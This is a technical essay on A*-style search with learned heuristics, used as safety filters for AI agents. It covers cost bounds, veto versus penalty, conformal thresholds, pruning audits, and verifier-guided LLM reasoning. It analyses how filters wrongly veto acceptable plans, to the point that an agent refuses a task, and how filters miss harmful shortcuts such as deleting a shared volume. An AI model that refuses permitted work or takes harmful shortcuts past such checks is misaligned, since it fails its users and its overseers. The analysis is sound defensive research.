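| 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The inconsistencies after the first step add up to 6, so a search that never reopens states returns a plan costing at most 25. The largest overestimate is 4, so a search that does reopen states returns one costing at most 23. Valenzano and colleagues built a map by adding detours to this path, and on that map the search without reopening returns a plan that costs 25 or arbitrarily close to it.

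If a search never reopens states it has already expanded, even an admissible heuristic, which never overestimates, can lead it to a suboptimal plan. In another of their maps, the best plan has six steps that cost 1 each. The heuristic alternates between accurate values and zero, and the search returns a plan that costs about 12.

Both ceilings are worst cases. In the route-finding tests, the inconsistency ceiling allowed routes 475% longer than the best, but the average route found without reopening was 18% longer. A safety heuristic can exaggerate the harm of any number of options outside the best plan without raising either ceiling, because the guarantee depends only on its errors along that plan. If several plans tie for best, the theorems hold for each of them, so the lowest of their ceilings applies.

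### A veto removes the ceiling

Both theorems require the heuristic to be safe in the search sense, meaning that its estimate must be finite wherever a goal is reachable. This is the most important condition for a safety heuristic, because a veto acts as an infinite estimate. If the heuristic wrongly vetoes a state on the only optimal plan, the largest overestimate is infinite, which makes the ceiling infinite too.

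The actual loss may still be small, or zero if the pruning is globally safe and a best plan survives. The overestimate theorem still holds on the smaller map left after the vetoes, so the total loss is at most the gap between the best plan and the best surviving plan, plus the largest overestimate on that surviving plan. But the heuristic's accuracy elsewhere does not limit the gap between the two plans, which depends on the alternatives the task offers.

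In the disk-space example, the harm limit is 5, and the filter estimates the harm of plan B at 6 when it is really 2. Suppose the agent uses a penalty instead of a veto and adds 3 units of cost for each unit of estimated harm above the limit. The last two columns show what happens if the filter also estimates plan A's harm at 6 instead of 2.

| Plan | Cost | Total with penalty | Total if A is misjudged too | Veto if A is misjudged too |
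|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear caches | 6 | 6 | 9 | blocked |
| B: delete old builds | 4 | 7 | 7 | blocked |
| C: delete a shared volume | 2 | 17 | 17 | blocked |

With the original estimates, the agent picks A, which has a cost of 6. The best acceptable plan is B, with a cost of 4, so the agent loses 2. The ceiling on this loss is 3, because B's true harm is within the limit and its whole penalty of 3 is an overestimate. The agent can choose another acceptable plan over B only if that plan's total is at most 7, so its cost is also at most 7, which is 3 more than B's cost.

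A veto would lead to the same choice and the same loss of 2, but only because A has a low cost. If clearing the caches cost 60, the agent with the penalty would pick B and lose nothing, while the agent with the veto would still pick A and lose 56.

The difference is greatest when the filter misjudges A as well. With the penalty, A's total rises to 9, so the agent picks B and the second error helps. With the veto, no plan is left and the agent refuses the task.

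### Penalties to order the search, a check to enforce the limit

These theorems limit extra cost, but a safety heuristic is meant to limit harm. People may tolerate a plan that takes 1.5 times as long as necessary, but not one that does 1.5 times as much harm. Suppose an agent used weighted A* with w = 1.5 to minimise harm, and the least harmful plan had a harm of 4. The theorem would allow a plan with a harm of 6, which is over the limit of 5.

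*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, makes a similar distinction. A penalty suits something that designers want to discourage or trade off against performance, where a hard limit may set a sharper boundary than the problem requires. But the convenience of penalties does not justify turning a non-negotiable requirement into a trade-off.

Raising a penalty is a poor way to make it behave like a limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a study of safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties such as quadratic ones typically match a limit exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity. Some penalties with a sharp corner can match it with a finite coefficient, but only under extra conditions. In practice, designers often need large coefficients that differ from problem to problem, which can make the agent overly conservative.

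The disk-space example has both problems. Any rate between 0.5 and 2 per unit of excess harm makes the agent choose B. Below that range, the agent deletes the shared volume, and above it, the agent falls back on A. The designers could find this range only by knowing the costs and harm estimates of all three plans in advance. A higher rate also raises the maximum possible loss. At 30 per unit, the mistaken penalty on B would be 30 instead of 3, and as the rate grows without limit, the penalty becomes a veto.

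A better answer to the objection is to use the penalty only to order the search and to enforce the harm limit separately. When a finished plan reaches the front of the queue, the program checks its harm. If the harm is over the limit, the program discards the plan and continues through the queue. If the filter had estimated C's harm at 4, C would carry no penalty and would come first with a total of 2, but the check would reject it before the agent deleted anything.

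With this arrangement, the ceilings limit the extra cost relative to the lowest-cost acceptable plan. The search also has to keep separate paths to the same state when their harm differs, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' method.

Other search methods also treat one quantity as a fixed limit and allow some slack in another. *A^SAR* (2025) plans search-and-rescue routes. The route's length must stay within a budget, but the expected time to find the missing person may exceed the optimum by a stated factor. Bounded-cost search takes an absolute limit instead of a factor and looks for any plan within that limit as quickly as possible. An owner would state a harm limit in the same way.

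The final check has to be more accurate than the heuristic. If it used the same estimates, it would reject B because it would estimate B's harm at 6. If A were misjudged too, the check would reject all three plans, and the agent would fail just as it did with the veto. The check can be slower than the heuristic because it examines only finished plans that reach the front of the queue, while the heuristic has to score every partial plan. For example, the check could include a trial run on a copy of the server, which might show that nothing depends on the old builds. Any acceptable plan that the check still rejects is lost, and no ceiling applies to that loss.

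## Proofs: which guarantees survive when the heuristic is learned

The upper bounds on extra cost depend on the heuristic's errors along the best plan. For a simple formula such as straight-line distance, a mathematician can bound these errors at every state. For a trained model, engineers have usually measured the errors only on a sample of tasks, which cannot prove that the model never overestimates. A sample can support a weaker claim about the average over similar tasks or about what happens with high probability.

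Both kinds of claim allow rare, large failures. An agent with an average loss of 1 may have a loss of 1 on every task, or it may find the best plan on 999 tasks and have a loss of 1,000 on one other. A guarantee that holds with 99% probability does not limit the loss in the other 1% of cases.

### How many training tasks are enough

Sakaue and Oki (2022) study how many sampled tasks engineers need before the average result on the sample is close to the average on new tasks from the same source. The result can be the cost of the plan, the running time or any other number computed from the search, provided it has a maximum, such as a time limit. Their answer covers all possible heuristics at once, so it holds however the engineers trained theirs.

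The number of training tasks needed depends on how freely a heuristic can do well on some tasks and badly on others. Sakaue and Oki construct four tasks on the same eight states, each with a best path of two steps and a worse path of three. For each of the 16 subsets of these tasks, some heuristic makes A* take the worse path on exactly the tasks in that subset. A heuristic could therefore take the best path on two training tasks and the worse path on the other two tasks.

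The pseudo-dimension measures this freedom. Each task in a set is given a pass mark, such as 2.5 steps in the example. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set for which heuristics can produce every pattern of passes and failures under some fixed choice of pass marks. The construction works with n − 4 tasks on n states, so the pseudo-dimension is at least n − 4.

If the pseudo-dimension is P and the result lies between 0 and H, a sufficient number of tasks is, up to a constant factor,

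(H²/t²) × (P·log(H/t) + log(1/δ))

With that many tasks, the sample average is within t of the true average with probability 1 − δ. Halving t takes roughly four times as many tasks.

The remaining step is to find an upper limit for P. Greedy search, which ranks states by h alone, is the easiest case. Its behaviour depends only on the order in which h ranks the n states, and there are n! possible orders. Producing every pattern on N tasks requires 2^N different behaviours, so 2^N can be at most n!, and N therefore grows no faster than n log n. A* ranks states by g + h, and g can take a huge number of values because many paths may lead to the same state, which raises the limit unless the costs are simple.

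| Setting for A* | P grows no faster than | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-negative costs | n² log n | Sakaue and Oki |
| At most k actions per state | n² log k | Sakaue and Oki |
| Whole-number costs of moderate size | n log n | Sakaue and Oki |
| Equal costs | n log n | Futuhi and Sturtevant |
| Equal costs, heuristic based on an abstraction with m states | m log n | Futuhi and Sturtevant |

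An abstraction is a simplified version of the problem that treats many states as one. For Rubik's Cube, it might track only the eight corner pieces, which reduces 4.33 × 10^19 states to about 88 million. With base-2 logarithms, m log n is then about 6 billion.

Without an abstraction, the limit for equal costs has little practical use. Futuhi and Sturtevant assume that the graph and the goal never change, so tasks differ only in their starting state. There are then fewer than n different tasks, so a sample of n log n tasks would be larger than the full list. For neural networks, they also prove limits that depend mainly on the number of layers and weights. These limits allow the goal to vary, which adds only a logarithmic term, but the graph is still fixed.

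These theorems show that training results are representative, whether good or bad. If an agent's plans were worse than optimal by 20 on average in training, they will be worse by about 20 on average on new tasks from the same source. Both papers also prove tighter bounds on this loss. Futuhi and Sturtevant bound the average loss on new tasks using the average, over the training tasks, of the largest overestimate along the best plan. The error term then shrinks with √(n/N) instead of √(n²/N), where N is the number of training tasks. On the corner-piece abstraction, they found that the gap between training and true averages shrank at roughly this rate.

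These theorems don't cover an agent that frees disk space on many servers, because each server has its own files and therefore its own states. Sakaue and Oki let the connections and costs vary between tasks, but every task must use the same set of states. They also exclude heuristics that take features of each task as input, which rules out a filter that reads the user's request. The proofs don't cover vetoes either, because they give every state a finite estimate. Designers could replace a veto with a very large penalty, but they would then need more training tasks.

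### Stopping when a plan is probably good enough

Instead of limiting the average loss, designers can limit how often the loss is too large. Stern, Felner and Holte (2011), in *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search*, adapt this idea from learning theory. A search meets their definition if, for a randomly drawn starting state,

Pr(cost of the plan ≤ w × cost of the best plan) > 1 − δ

Bounded-suboptimal search is the special case in which δ is zero. A small positive δ lets the program stop earlier, when it has found a plan that is probably good enough but has not yet proved that it is.

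To determine when a search could stop, Stern and colleagues solved 1,000 sliding-tile puzzles optimally and recorded each puzzle's true cost divided by the heuristic's estimate at the start. Suppose the estimate for a new puzzle is 50, the search has found a plan that costs 60, and the user wants to be 90% confident that the plan is within 10% of the best. The plan is close enough if the best cost is at least 60/1.1, or 54.5, which is 1.09 times the estimate. Just over 90% of the sampled puzzles had a ratio of at least 1.09, so the search stops. If the plan cost 70, the ratio would have to be at least 1.27, which fewer than 10% of the puzzles reached, so the search would continue.

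On 100 other puzzles, this rule greatly reduced the amount of searching. In one setting, where the target was a plan within 25% of the best, the search expanded an average of 7,079 states when certainty was required and 1,786 at 95% confidence. All 100 plans met the target at 95% confidence and also at 50%, so the rule was stricter than necessary on these puzzles.

The guarantee limits how often the agent's plan exceeds the optimal cost by more than the stated factor. It assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, and that the designers can solve the sampled ones optimally. Even with a 95% guarantee, the agent could fail on every task involving an unusual kind of server if those tasks make up 5% of the total. The guarantee covers only cost, so the agent still needs a separate check for harm.

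### Setting the veto threshold with held-out plans

In the disk-space example, the designers could not tell from the harm estimates alone where to set the veto threshold. They can set it using held-out plans, which they have labelled as acceptable or harmful but not used in training. Conformal prediction is a standard way to turn such data into a guarantee.

Suppose the designers have 99 held-out acceptable plans. They score each plan with the filter, sort the scores and set the threshold at the 95th-lowest. If a new acceptable plan comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter vetoes it only if it lands in one of the top five, so the probability of a false prune is at most 5%. (This is an average over possible sets of 99 plans, and the rate for a particular set may be somewhat higher or lower.)

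The argument holds even if the filter is inaccurate. If the filter scores many acceptable plans as very harmful, the threshold ends up high and lets more hazards through. To limit missed hazards instead, the designers can score 99 harmful plans and veto everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest. A new harmful plan then has at most a 5% chance of passing. One threshold can meet both limits only if the 95th-lowest score among acceptable plans is below the fifth-lowest among harmful ones. If it isn't, the designers have to accept more errors of one kind or build a better filter.

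Both limits assume exchangeability, meaning the new plan could swap places with any held-out plan without changing the probabilities. This fails if the agent starts a new kind of work or if someone writes plans to fool the filter. Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is a rate across all acceptable plans. If a tenth of those plans delete old builds, the filter could block half of that tenth and none of the rest.

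### From errors per step to errors per plan

A filter that runs during search usually checks each step of a plan, and a single wrong veto is enough to discard the plan. Let e be the false-prune rate per check and d the number of checks. If the errors are independent, the probability that an acceptable plan survives is

(1 − e)^d

With an error rate of 1% per check and 50 checks, an acceptable plan passes them all with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the filter discards about 39% of acceptable plans. To keep the loss below 5%, the designers would need an error rate of about 0.1% per check.

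Ernandes and Gori published a formula of this kind for learned cost estimates in 2004. *Utilising Uncertainty for Efficient Learning of Likely-Admissible Heuristics* (Marom and Rosman, 2020) states that if each estimate has probability α of not being too high, A* returns the best plan with probability at least α^d, where d is the length of that plan. The probability can exceed α^d because an overestimate, unlike a wrong veto, doesn't always make the search miss the best plan. Stern and colleagues point out that the formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the length of the best plan until the program has solved the task.

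Errors within one plan are often related. If a plan deletes 50 similar cache files, the filter may misjudge all of them or none, and the loss is then closer to 1% than to 39%. Errors can also be negatively related, which means they tend to fall on different plans. The filter could then discard up to 50% of the plans, because 50 checks that each have a 1% error rate can affect at most half of them.

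Designers can avoid these assumptions by calibrating on whole plans. They record the highest harm estimate at any step of each held-out acceptable plan, then set the threshold from these maximums. A new plan from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of having any step pruned, regardless of how the errors are related. The threshold will usually be higher than one based on single steps, so more hazards will pass.

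An agent fails the task only if the filter blocks every acceptable plan. Suppose there are three such plans, each with 50 checks and a 39% chance of being blocked. If the errors are independent, the filter blocks all three with probability 0.39³, or about 6%. If it makes the same mistakes on all three, the probability is still 39%. For plans that begin with the same steps, the probability falls in between, because one wrong veto on a shared step removes them all.

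| Error rate per check | How the three plans are related | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Independent errors | 6% |
| 1% | Same first 25 steps, otherwise independent | 23% |
| 1% | Same errors on all three | 39% |
| 0.5% | Same errors on all three | 22% |

Correlation between errors can therefore matter more than their rate, and here making the errors independent helps more than halving the rate. If the filter made the same mistakes on all three plans, the designers would have to cut its error rate to about 0.13% to match the 6% in the first row. Shared mistakes are likely when a filter reacts to a surface feature. Most ways of freeing disk space involve deleting something, so a filter that treats every deletion as dangerous may veto both clearing caches and removing old builds.

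The same problem affects the decision to stop searching. Pearl and Kim (1982) proposed a rule that lets a program stop when each partial plan in its queue has only a small chance of leading to a better result. But if two partial plans each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one leads to a better result can be as high as 20%. In *Search-aware Conditions for Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search*, Stern, Felner and Holte (2012) therefore multiply the chances that each plan in the queue will not lead to a better result. They prove that this is valid if the chances are not negatively correlated.

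### How search changes the error rate

All these calculations need an error rate, and the rate measured on random states may not apply during a search. *Predicting the Performance of IDA\*, using Conditional Distributions* (Zahavi, Felner and colleagues, 2014) found this problem in a formula that predicts how many states a search will expand. (IDA* is a version of A* that repeats a depth-first search with a rising cost limit.) The formula used one fixed distribution of heuristic values for the whole search. Its predictions were excellent in the original tests, but they could be very inaccurate for a single starting state at practical depths, where the mix of values was different. The replacement formula makes the probability of each value depend on where in the search it occurs.

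Stern and colleagues faced the same difference in 2012. Their stopping rule needs the heuristic's error for every state in the queue, including states close to the goal, where heuristics are often more accurate. A sample of random starting states contains few of these, so they walked backwards from the goal for varying distances. They also kept a separate error distribution for each range of the estimate, such as 1 to 5 and 6 to 10.

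A safety filter can change the mix of options an agent considers. When the filter blocks the usual way of doing a task, the agent turns to less common options, on which the filter may have had little training. Suppose 90% of acceptable options are routine, with a false-prune rate of 0.5%, and 10% are unusual, with a rate of 5.5%. The overall rate in a random sample of acceptable options is then 1%. If half the acceptable options in the agent's plans are unusual, the rate is 3%, and the share of acceptable 50-step plans that the filter discards rises from 39% to 78%.

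Search makes missed hazards more likely too. If a filter lets through 5% of harmful options and the agent considers 20 harmful options, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets through, assuming the errors are independent. If harmful shortcuts cost less, as plan C does, the agent will tend to choose one the filter missed. Calibrating on options from real searches gives a more relevant error rate, but changing the threshold changes which options later searches reach, so the designers have to measure the error rate again.

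False prunes are also harder to notice than missed hazards. Somebody will probably complain if the agent deletes a shared volume, but if the filter wrongly vetoes the deletion of old builds, the agent never carries it out, so the logs contain no evidence that it was acceptable. Engineers who retrain the filter on the outcomes of completed actions will have no examples that would correct the mistake. A penalty at least lets the agent try such an option occasionally, when the alternatives score badly enough.

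### Auditing pruned branches

Designers can look for false prunes by exploring a random sample of pruned branches offline. The program records each prune and the partial plan that led to it. Later, a slower process resumes the search from the sampled points and checks whether it can reach an acceptable plan. The sample comes from the agent's own searches, so it reflects the options the agent meets.

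The audit measures the share of vetoes that were wrong, which can be very different from the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable options that were vetoed. Suppose the filter vetoed 1,000 options and the audit suggests that 20% of those vetoes were wrong. The filter then blocked about 200 acceptable options. If it let another 19,800 acceptable options through, its false-positive rate is about 1%.

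Showing that mistakes are rare takes many audits. If 300 randomly chosen vetoes all turn out to be correct, the designers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of vetoes are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 vetoes, all correct. Each audit may also take longer than the original search, since the pruned branch can be very large. If an audit runs out of time before it finds an acceptable plan, the result is unknown, and counting it as a correct veto would make the filter look better than it is.

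When the process finds an acceptable plan, the designers should compare its cost with the cost of the plan the agent used, to identify which false prunes led the agent to a more costly plan.

Exploring a pruned branch of a puzzle takes only computing time, but trying a vetoed action on a real server could cause the harm the filter was meant to prevent. If 80% of vetoes are correct and the designers let the agent test ten vetoed actions, about eight will break the harm limit. Testing on a copy of the server avoids most of this danger, but it may not reveal that a colleague needs one of the deleted files. Human reviewers can judge an action without running it, though they may make the same mistakes as the filter, especially if it was trained on their past judgements.

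Live tests are easier to justify for actions that the agent can undo, if the temporary harm also stays within the limit. But filters should be strictest about irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, so live tests would leave many of the strictest vetoes unchecked.

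## Experiments: learned heuristics on puzzles and reasoning problems

For many puzzles, a program can compute the true distance from any state to the goal, so researchers can count a heuristic's overestimates. Puzzles are therefore good for testing how accurate a learned heuristic can become when its training labels are perfect, and how its remaining errors affect a search.

Puzzles can't show how well a model estimates harm. The heuristics in these experiments estimate distance, or the chance that a line of reasoning is correct, and both can be settled once the answer is available. A harm filter is trained on labels that people dispute and applied to situations unlike its training data, so its error rates will probably be higher than the ones below.

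### Giving up the guarantee

Agostinelli, McAleer and colleagues (2019), in *Solving the Rubik's Cube with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search*, trained a neural network to estimate how many moves a scrambled cube is from being solved. They scrambled solved cubes by a random number of moves and repeatedly adjusted the network's estimate for each state towards one more than its lowest estimate for any neighbouring state. The training penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, so the network's estimates were not guaranteed to be admissible. Their system, DeepCubeA, used these estimates in a version of weighted A*.

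DeepCubeA solved all 1,000 test cubes, 60.3% of them by a shortest route. Its solutions were two moves too long in 36.4% of cases and four moves too long in 3.3%, an average excess of less than one move. Some of this excess may come from the weighting rather than the network. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, it found a shortest solution 97% of the time and took 19 seconds on average, while a solver that guarantees the shortest solution took over an hour.

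Results on hard cases were much worse than the averages. With 15 tiles, DeepCubeA found a shortest solution to 99.4% of randomly scrambled puzzles, but to only 3 of the 17 positions furthest from the goal. Its solutions to those 17 were on average 2.8 moves longer than the shortest possible.

### Training a network not to overestimate

Futuhi and Sturtevant tried to keep the guarantee by training networks to reproduce pattern databases. A pattern database stores exact distances for a simplified puzzle, such as the fewest moves needed to solve only the cube's eight corner pieces from each of their 88 million arrangements. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many moves as solving its corners, so the stored number is an admissible estimate.

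These databases can be very large. The usual way to compress one is to group its entries and keep only the lowest number in each group. This never creates an overestimate, but it makes many estimates lower and so less useful. A network may fit more information into the same space, at the risk of sometimes overestimating.

The networks give a probability to each possible distance. Suppose the true distance is 8, and a network gives a probability of 0.3 to 7, 0.5 to 8 and 0.2 to 9. Ordinary training looks only at the 0.5 on the correct answer, so it treats a mistaken 9 no differently from a mistaken 7. Futuhi and Sturtevant also give credit for probability on distances that are too low. For a true distance d, the credit is

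(1/d)^β × p(1) + (2/d)^β × p(2) + … + (d/d)^β × p(d)

where p(k) is the probability on distance k. With β = 1, the network in the example gets 0.3 × 7/8 + 0.5, or about 0.76. If it moved the 0.2 from 9 to 7, its credit would rise to about 0.94. If it moved the 0.2 to 8, the credit would rise slightly further, to 0.96. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this credit, plus a small amount of the ordinary penalty. When progress stalled, Futuhi and Sturtevant lowered β, which makes underestimates less costly.

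The table compares this cautious training with ordinary training and with compressed databases of about the same size. A higher average estimate guides a search better, as long as the estimates are not too high. The last two columns show the reported error rates multiplied by the number of states.

| Pieces in the database | States | Average: exact | Average: compressed | Average: cautious | Average: ordinary | Overestimates: cautious | Overestimates: ordinary |
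|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88 million | 8.76 | 6.84 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 26 | 176,000 |
| 7 edges | 511 million | 8.51 | 6.83 | 7.45 | 8.44 | 10,000 | 7.2 million |
| 6 edges | 43 million | 7.65 | 6.68 | 6.92 | 7.46 | 3,800 | 3.8 million |

Cautious training removed nearly all the overestimates and still guided the search better than compressing the databases did. On the edge databases, its estimates were lower than those from ordinary training. On the corner database they were barely lower, and the network matched the full database's average estimate using 1.89 megabytes instead of 44.

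The six-edge database is difficult partly because 87% of its states are seven or eight moves from the goal, so a network can do well by predicting one of those numbers. Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained a network on the difference between this database and a smaller one for four edges, where the values are more evenly spread. This network made about 130 overestimates instead of 3,800, but it was also larger.

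Shrinking a network eventually made it less accurate. On the corner database, a network of 0.86 megabytes made as few overestimates as the original, but one of 0.24 megabytes overestimated about one state in a thousand. Designers who want a very small filter may face the same problem.

### What one error in a million leaves

Futuhi and Sturtevant measured error rates from 3 in 10 million to 9 in 100,000, but summarise them as about one in a million. They call the corner network fully admissible, although its reported rate amounts to errors on about 26 arrangements.

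Even a true overestimation rate of one in a million would leave 1,000 overestimated states in a space of a billion, and about 43 trillion in that of the full Rubik's Cube. The proof that A* finds an optimal plan fails if the heuristic overestimates even one state.

Most of these errors would not affect the result, because the loss depends only on errors along a best plan. If the errors were scattered at random, about one 20-move plan in 50,000 would contain one. Futuhi and Sturtevant also measure errors against the database, which gives only a lower bound, so an estimate one move above the corner distance may still be well below the distance for the whole cube.

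A program that can check every state can repair the errors. *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Cost-Bounded DFS* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2025) describes a 2008 method that puts the states with overestimates in a separate table. A table of 26 exceptions would take almost no space and restore the guarantee. Designers of a harm filter can't do this because they have no complete list of the situations the agent might meet.

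The same paper measures whether a learned heuristic saves time. On 50 scrambled cubes, searches with a learned corner heuristic generated 13 million states on average, compared with 29 million for the fastest search with a compressed database of equal size. But the learned-heuristic searches took 5.1 seconds even with two graphics processors, while the database search took 2.7 seconds. On the 15-tile puzzle, the learned heuristic reduced the number of generated states by about 95% but made the search almost ten times slower. Table lookups are so fast that the learned heuristics' better estimates did not make up for the extra time needed to compute them.

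### Admissible by test

Pattern databases give a network exact answers to copy. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, trained networks without them, using DeepCubeA's method of updating each estimate from its neighbours. Three changes push the estimates down:

- The training target for each state is 0.1 lower than the usual one, unless a simple admissible heuristic already gives a higher value.
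- An overestimate of the target costs 100 times as much as an equal underestimate.
- After training, the program runs the network on 10,000 scrambled puzzles, finds the largest amount by which an estimate exceeds the number of scrambling moves, and subtracts that amount from every later estimate.

In a separate test on the 8-puzzle (a sliding puzzle with eight tiles), the lower targets alone kept 91.8% of estimates admissible. The lopsided penalty raised this to 98.0%, and the subtraction removed the remaining overestimates.

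The main tests covered the 8-puzzle, a 2×2 Rubik's Cube and Lights Out, in which pressing a light on a 3×3 grid switches it and its neighbours. The baseline was a simple admissible heuristic, which for the cube was zero everywhere.

| Puzzle | Heuristic | Estimates with no observed overestimate | Puzzles solved | States expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out | baseline | 100% | 100% | 495.5 |
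| Lights Out | ordinary network | 100% | 100% | 205.7 |
| Lights Out | cautious network | 100% | 100% | 329.3 |
| 8-puzzle | baseline | 100% | 100% | 17.5 |
| 8-puzzle | ordinary network | 66% | 100% | 11.7 |
| 8-puzzle | cautious network | 100% | 100% | 13.8 |
| 2×2 cube | baseline | 100% | 2% | 735.0 |
| 2×2 cube | ordinary network | 76% | 74% | 141.7 |
| 2×2 cube | cautious network | 100% | 58% | 212.3 |

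The cautious networks beat the baselines, and every solution they found was as short as the reference solution. But they expanded 60% more states than ordinary networks on Lights Out and 18% more on the 8-puzzle. On the cube, where each search was limited to 1,000 states, they solved 58% of the puzzles, compared with 74% for ordinary networks.

This extra search improved the solutions very little. The ordinary network overestimated a third of the 8-puzzle's starting positions, yet every solution it found was optimal. On the cube, its solutions were only 0.03% longer than optimal on average. Weighted A* with the ordinary network solved 82% of the cubes, with solutions 2.1% longer than optimal. Anyone who can accept slightly longer solutions would do better with that combination than with the cautious network.

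The 100% result is also weaker evidence than it seems that the cautious networks never overestimate. Finding no overestimates in 10,000 test positions means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.03% for positions drawn the same way. The test scrambles were at most ten moves long, while the hardest 8-puzzle positions take 31 moves to solve.

The program can also subtract too little. Sahay describes the number of scrambling moves as a conservative stand-in for the true distance, but it isn't conservative here, because it can exceed that distance and hide overestimates. Suppose ten scrambling moves partly cancel out and leave the cube four moves from solved. If the network estimates seven, it overestimates by three, but the program records no error because seven is less than ten. The cube's 100% has the same weakness, because Sahay checked those estimates against the number of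 scrambling moves too.

Lights Out provides firmer evidence, because it has only 512 states and Sahay checked them all against exact distances. The ordinary network overestimated 69 of them and the cautious network none. Sahay does not explain why the earlier sampled test of the ordinary network on the same puzzle showed no overestimates.

### Using known bounds in training

Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, train a network on optimal plan costs and use an admissible heuristic as a floor for its estimates. They argue against training the network to imitate the admissible heuristic, because the result is a noisy copy that is no longer admissible. In their method, the network predicts a bell curve of possible costs, the program cuts off the part below the floor, and the search uses the average of what remains. The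 networks learned faster this way and produced better heuristics, but these heuristics are still inadmissible because the floor does not prevent overestimates.

An upper bound would prevent estimates that are too high. Núñez-Molina and colleagues point out that the cost of any known plan from a state is an upper bound on the cost of the best plan, though they leave the use of this bound to later work. Designers could apply the same idea to harm. If the agent already knows a way to finish the task with a harm of 2, the least possible harm of finishing it is at most 2, so a filter that estimates it at 6 must be wrong.

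### Language models that discard partial solutions

A language model can solve a mathematics problem by writing one step at a time. In beam search, the program generates several candidate next steps and scores the resulting partial solutions with a learned heuristic called a verifier. It keeps the few with the highest scores and permanently discards the rest, so a low score acts as a veto. The simplest alternative is repeated sampling, in which the model writes many complete solutions independently and discards nothing along the way.

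Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared the two methods on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They used two small models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two kinds of verifier, one that predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer and one that predicts whether each step is correct. A problem counted as solved if at least one of the completed solutions was right.

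With one completed solution, search did better than repeated sampling in every setting. As the number of solutions grew, repeated sampling overtook search, in some cases with as few as four. The table shows search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH problems, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath with the verifier that predicts the final answer.

| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
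| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with no Level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

If anything, the comparison gave search an advantage, because the program generated eight candidate steps for every partial solution it kept. Search did worst on hard and unfamiliar problems, where its designers would most want it to help.

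To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the program had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. This happened most often at steps where few candidates were valid. A harm filter may have the same weakness when the agent has few acceptable options.

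Generating more candidates made valid partial solutions available for more of the problems, but the verifier's success at keeping one improved only slightly, levelled off or fell. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains this with the statistics of extreme values. The more bad candidates there are, the more likely one of them is to get a high score by chance.

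Suppose only one candidate is valid, and its correct score is 2 points higher than any other candidate's. The verifier adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point to each score, and the program keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

| Invalid candidates | Chance of discarding the valid one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 7 | 29% |
| 63 | 62% |

The verifier is equally accurate in all three rows. Keeping more candidates helps, because the valid one is then pruned only if several invalid ones outscore it, but it doesn't remove the problem.

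More elaborate searches have similar trouble. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* found that searching a tree of partial solutions did no better than best-of-N, despite using more compute.

In best-of-N, the model writes N complete solutions and the program returns the one the verifier scores highest. According to *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), the verifier's scores became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. The tree searches that did best either relied only on the scores of finished solutions or tolerated a weak-looking step that led to something better.

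These results may not carry over to the much larger models of 2026, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger verifiers prune better. Their measure also favors repeated sampling, because 32 attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. A program can often do that for computer code or formal proofs, but for other problems the verifier has to choose among the finished solutions and may choose badly.

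Several remedies rely less on the verifier's exact ranking. Yu and colleagues sample partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores. The share of steps at which a valid partial solution survived rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points, with the largest gains on unfamiliar problems. Joo and Klabjan keep a set of partial solutions that score well but differ from one another, since a verifier is likely to make the same mistake on similar ones. This improved guided search by 17% to 35% on average without retraining and beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

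*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a search that applies an external reward model only to complete answers. It prunes partial answers using probabilities that it estimates by sampling their continuations. This resembles using a harm penalty to order the search and a separate check for finished plans. But an agent can't sample the consequences of deleting a file as easily as a language model can sample the rest of a proof, which it only has to write.

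## Experiments: safety filters for simulated agents

In a simulator, researchers can let an agent crash thousands of times and record both the crashes and the reward the agent earns. This lets them measure how much harm a filter prevents and how much reward the agent loses because of it. The designers also decide in advance what counts as a crash, which avoids most of the disagreement over harm that complicates real tasks.

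### Moving before the plan is finished

A robot often has to move before its planner has found a complete route to the goal. In real-time search, the planner gets a fixed amount of time for each decision. A standard method, LSS-LRTA*, runs A* from the agent's current state until the time is up and then sends the agent towards the most promising state the search has reached. This works if the agent can always recover from a bad move. But if the agent is a car and in the most promising state it is heading for a wall too fast to stop, the next search will start too late to prevent the crash.

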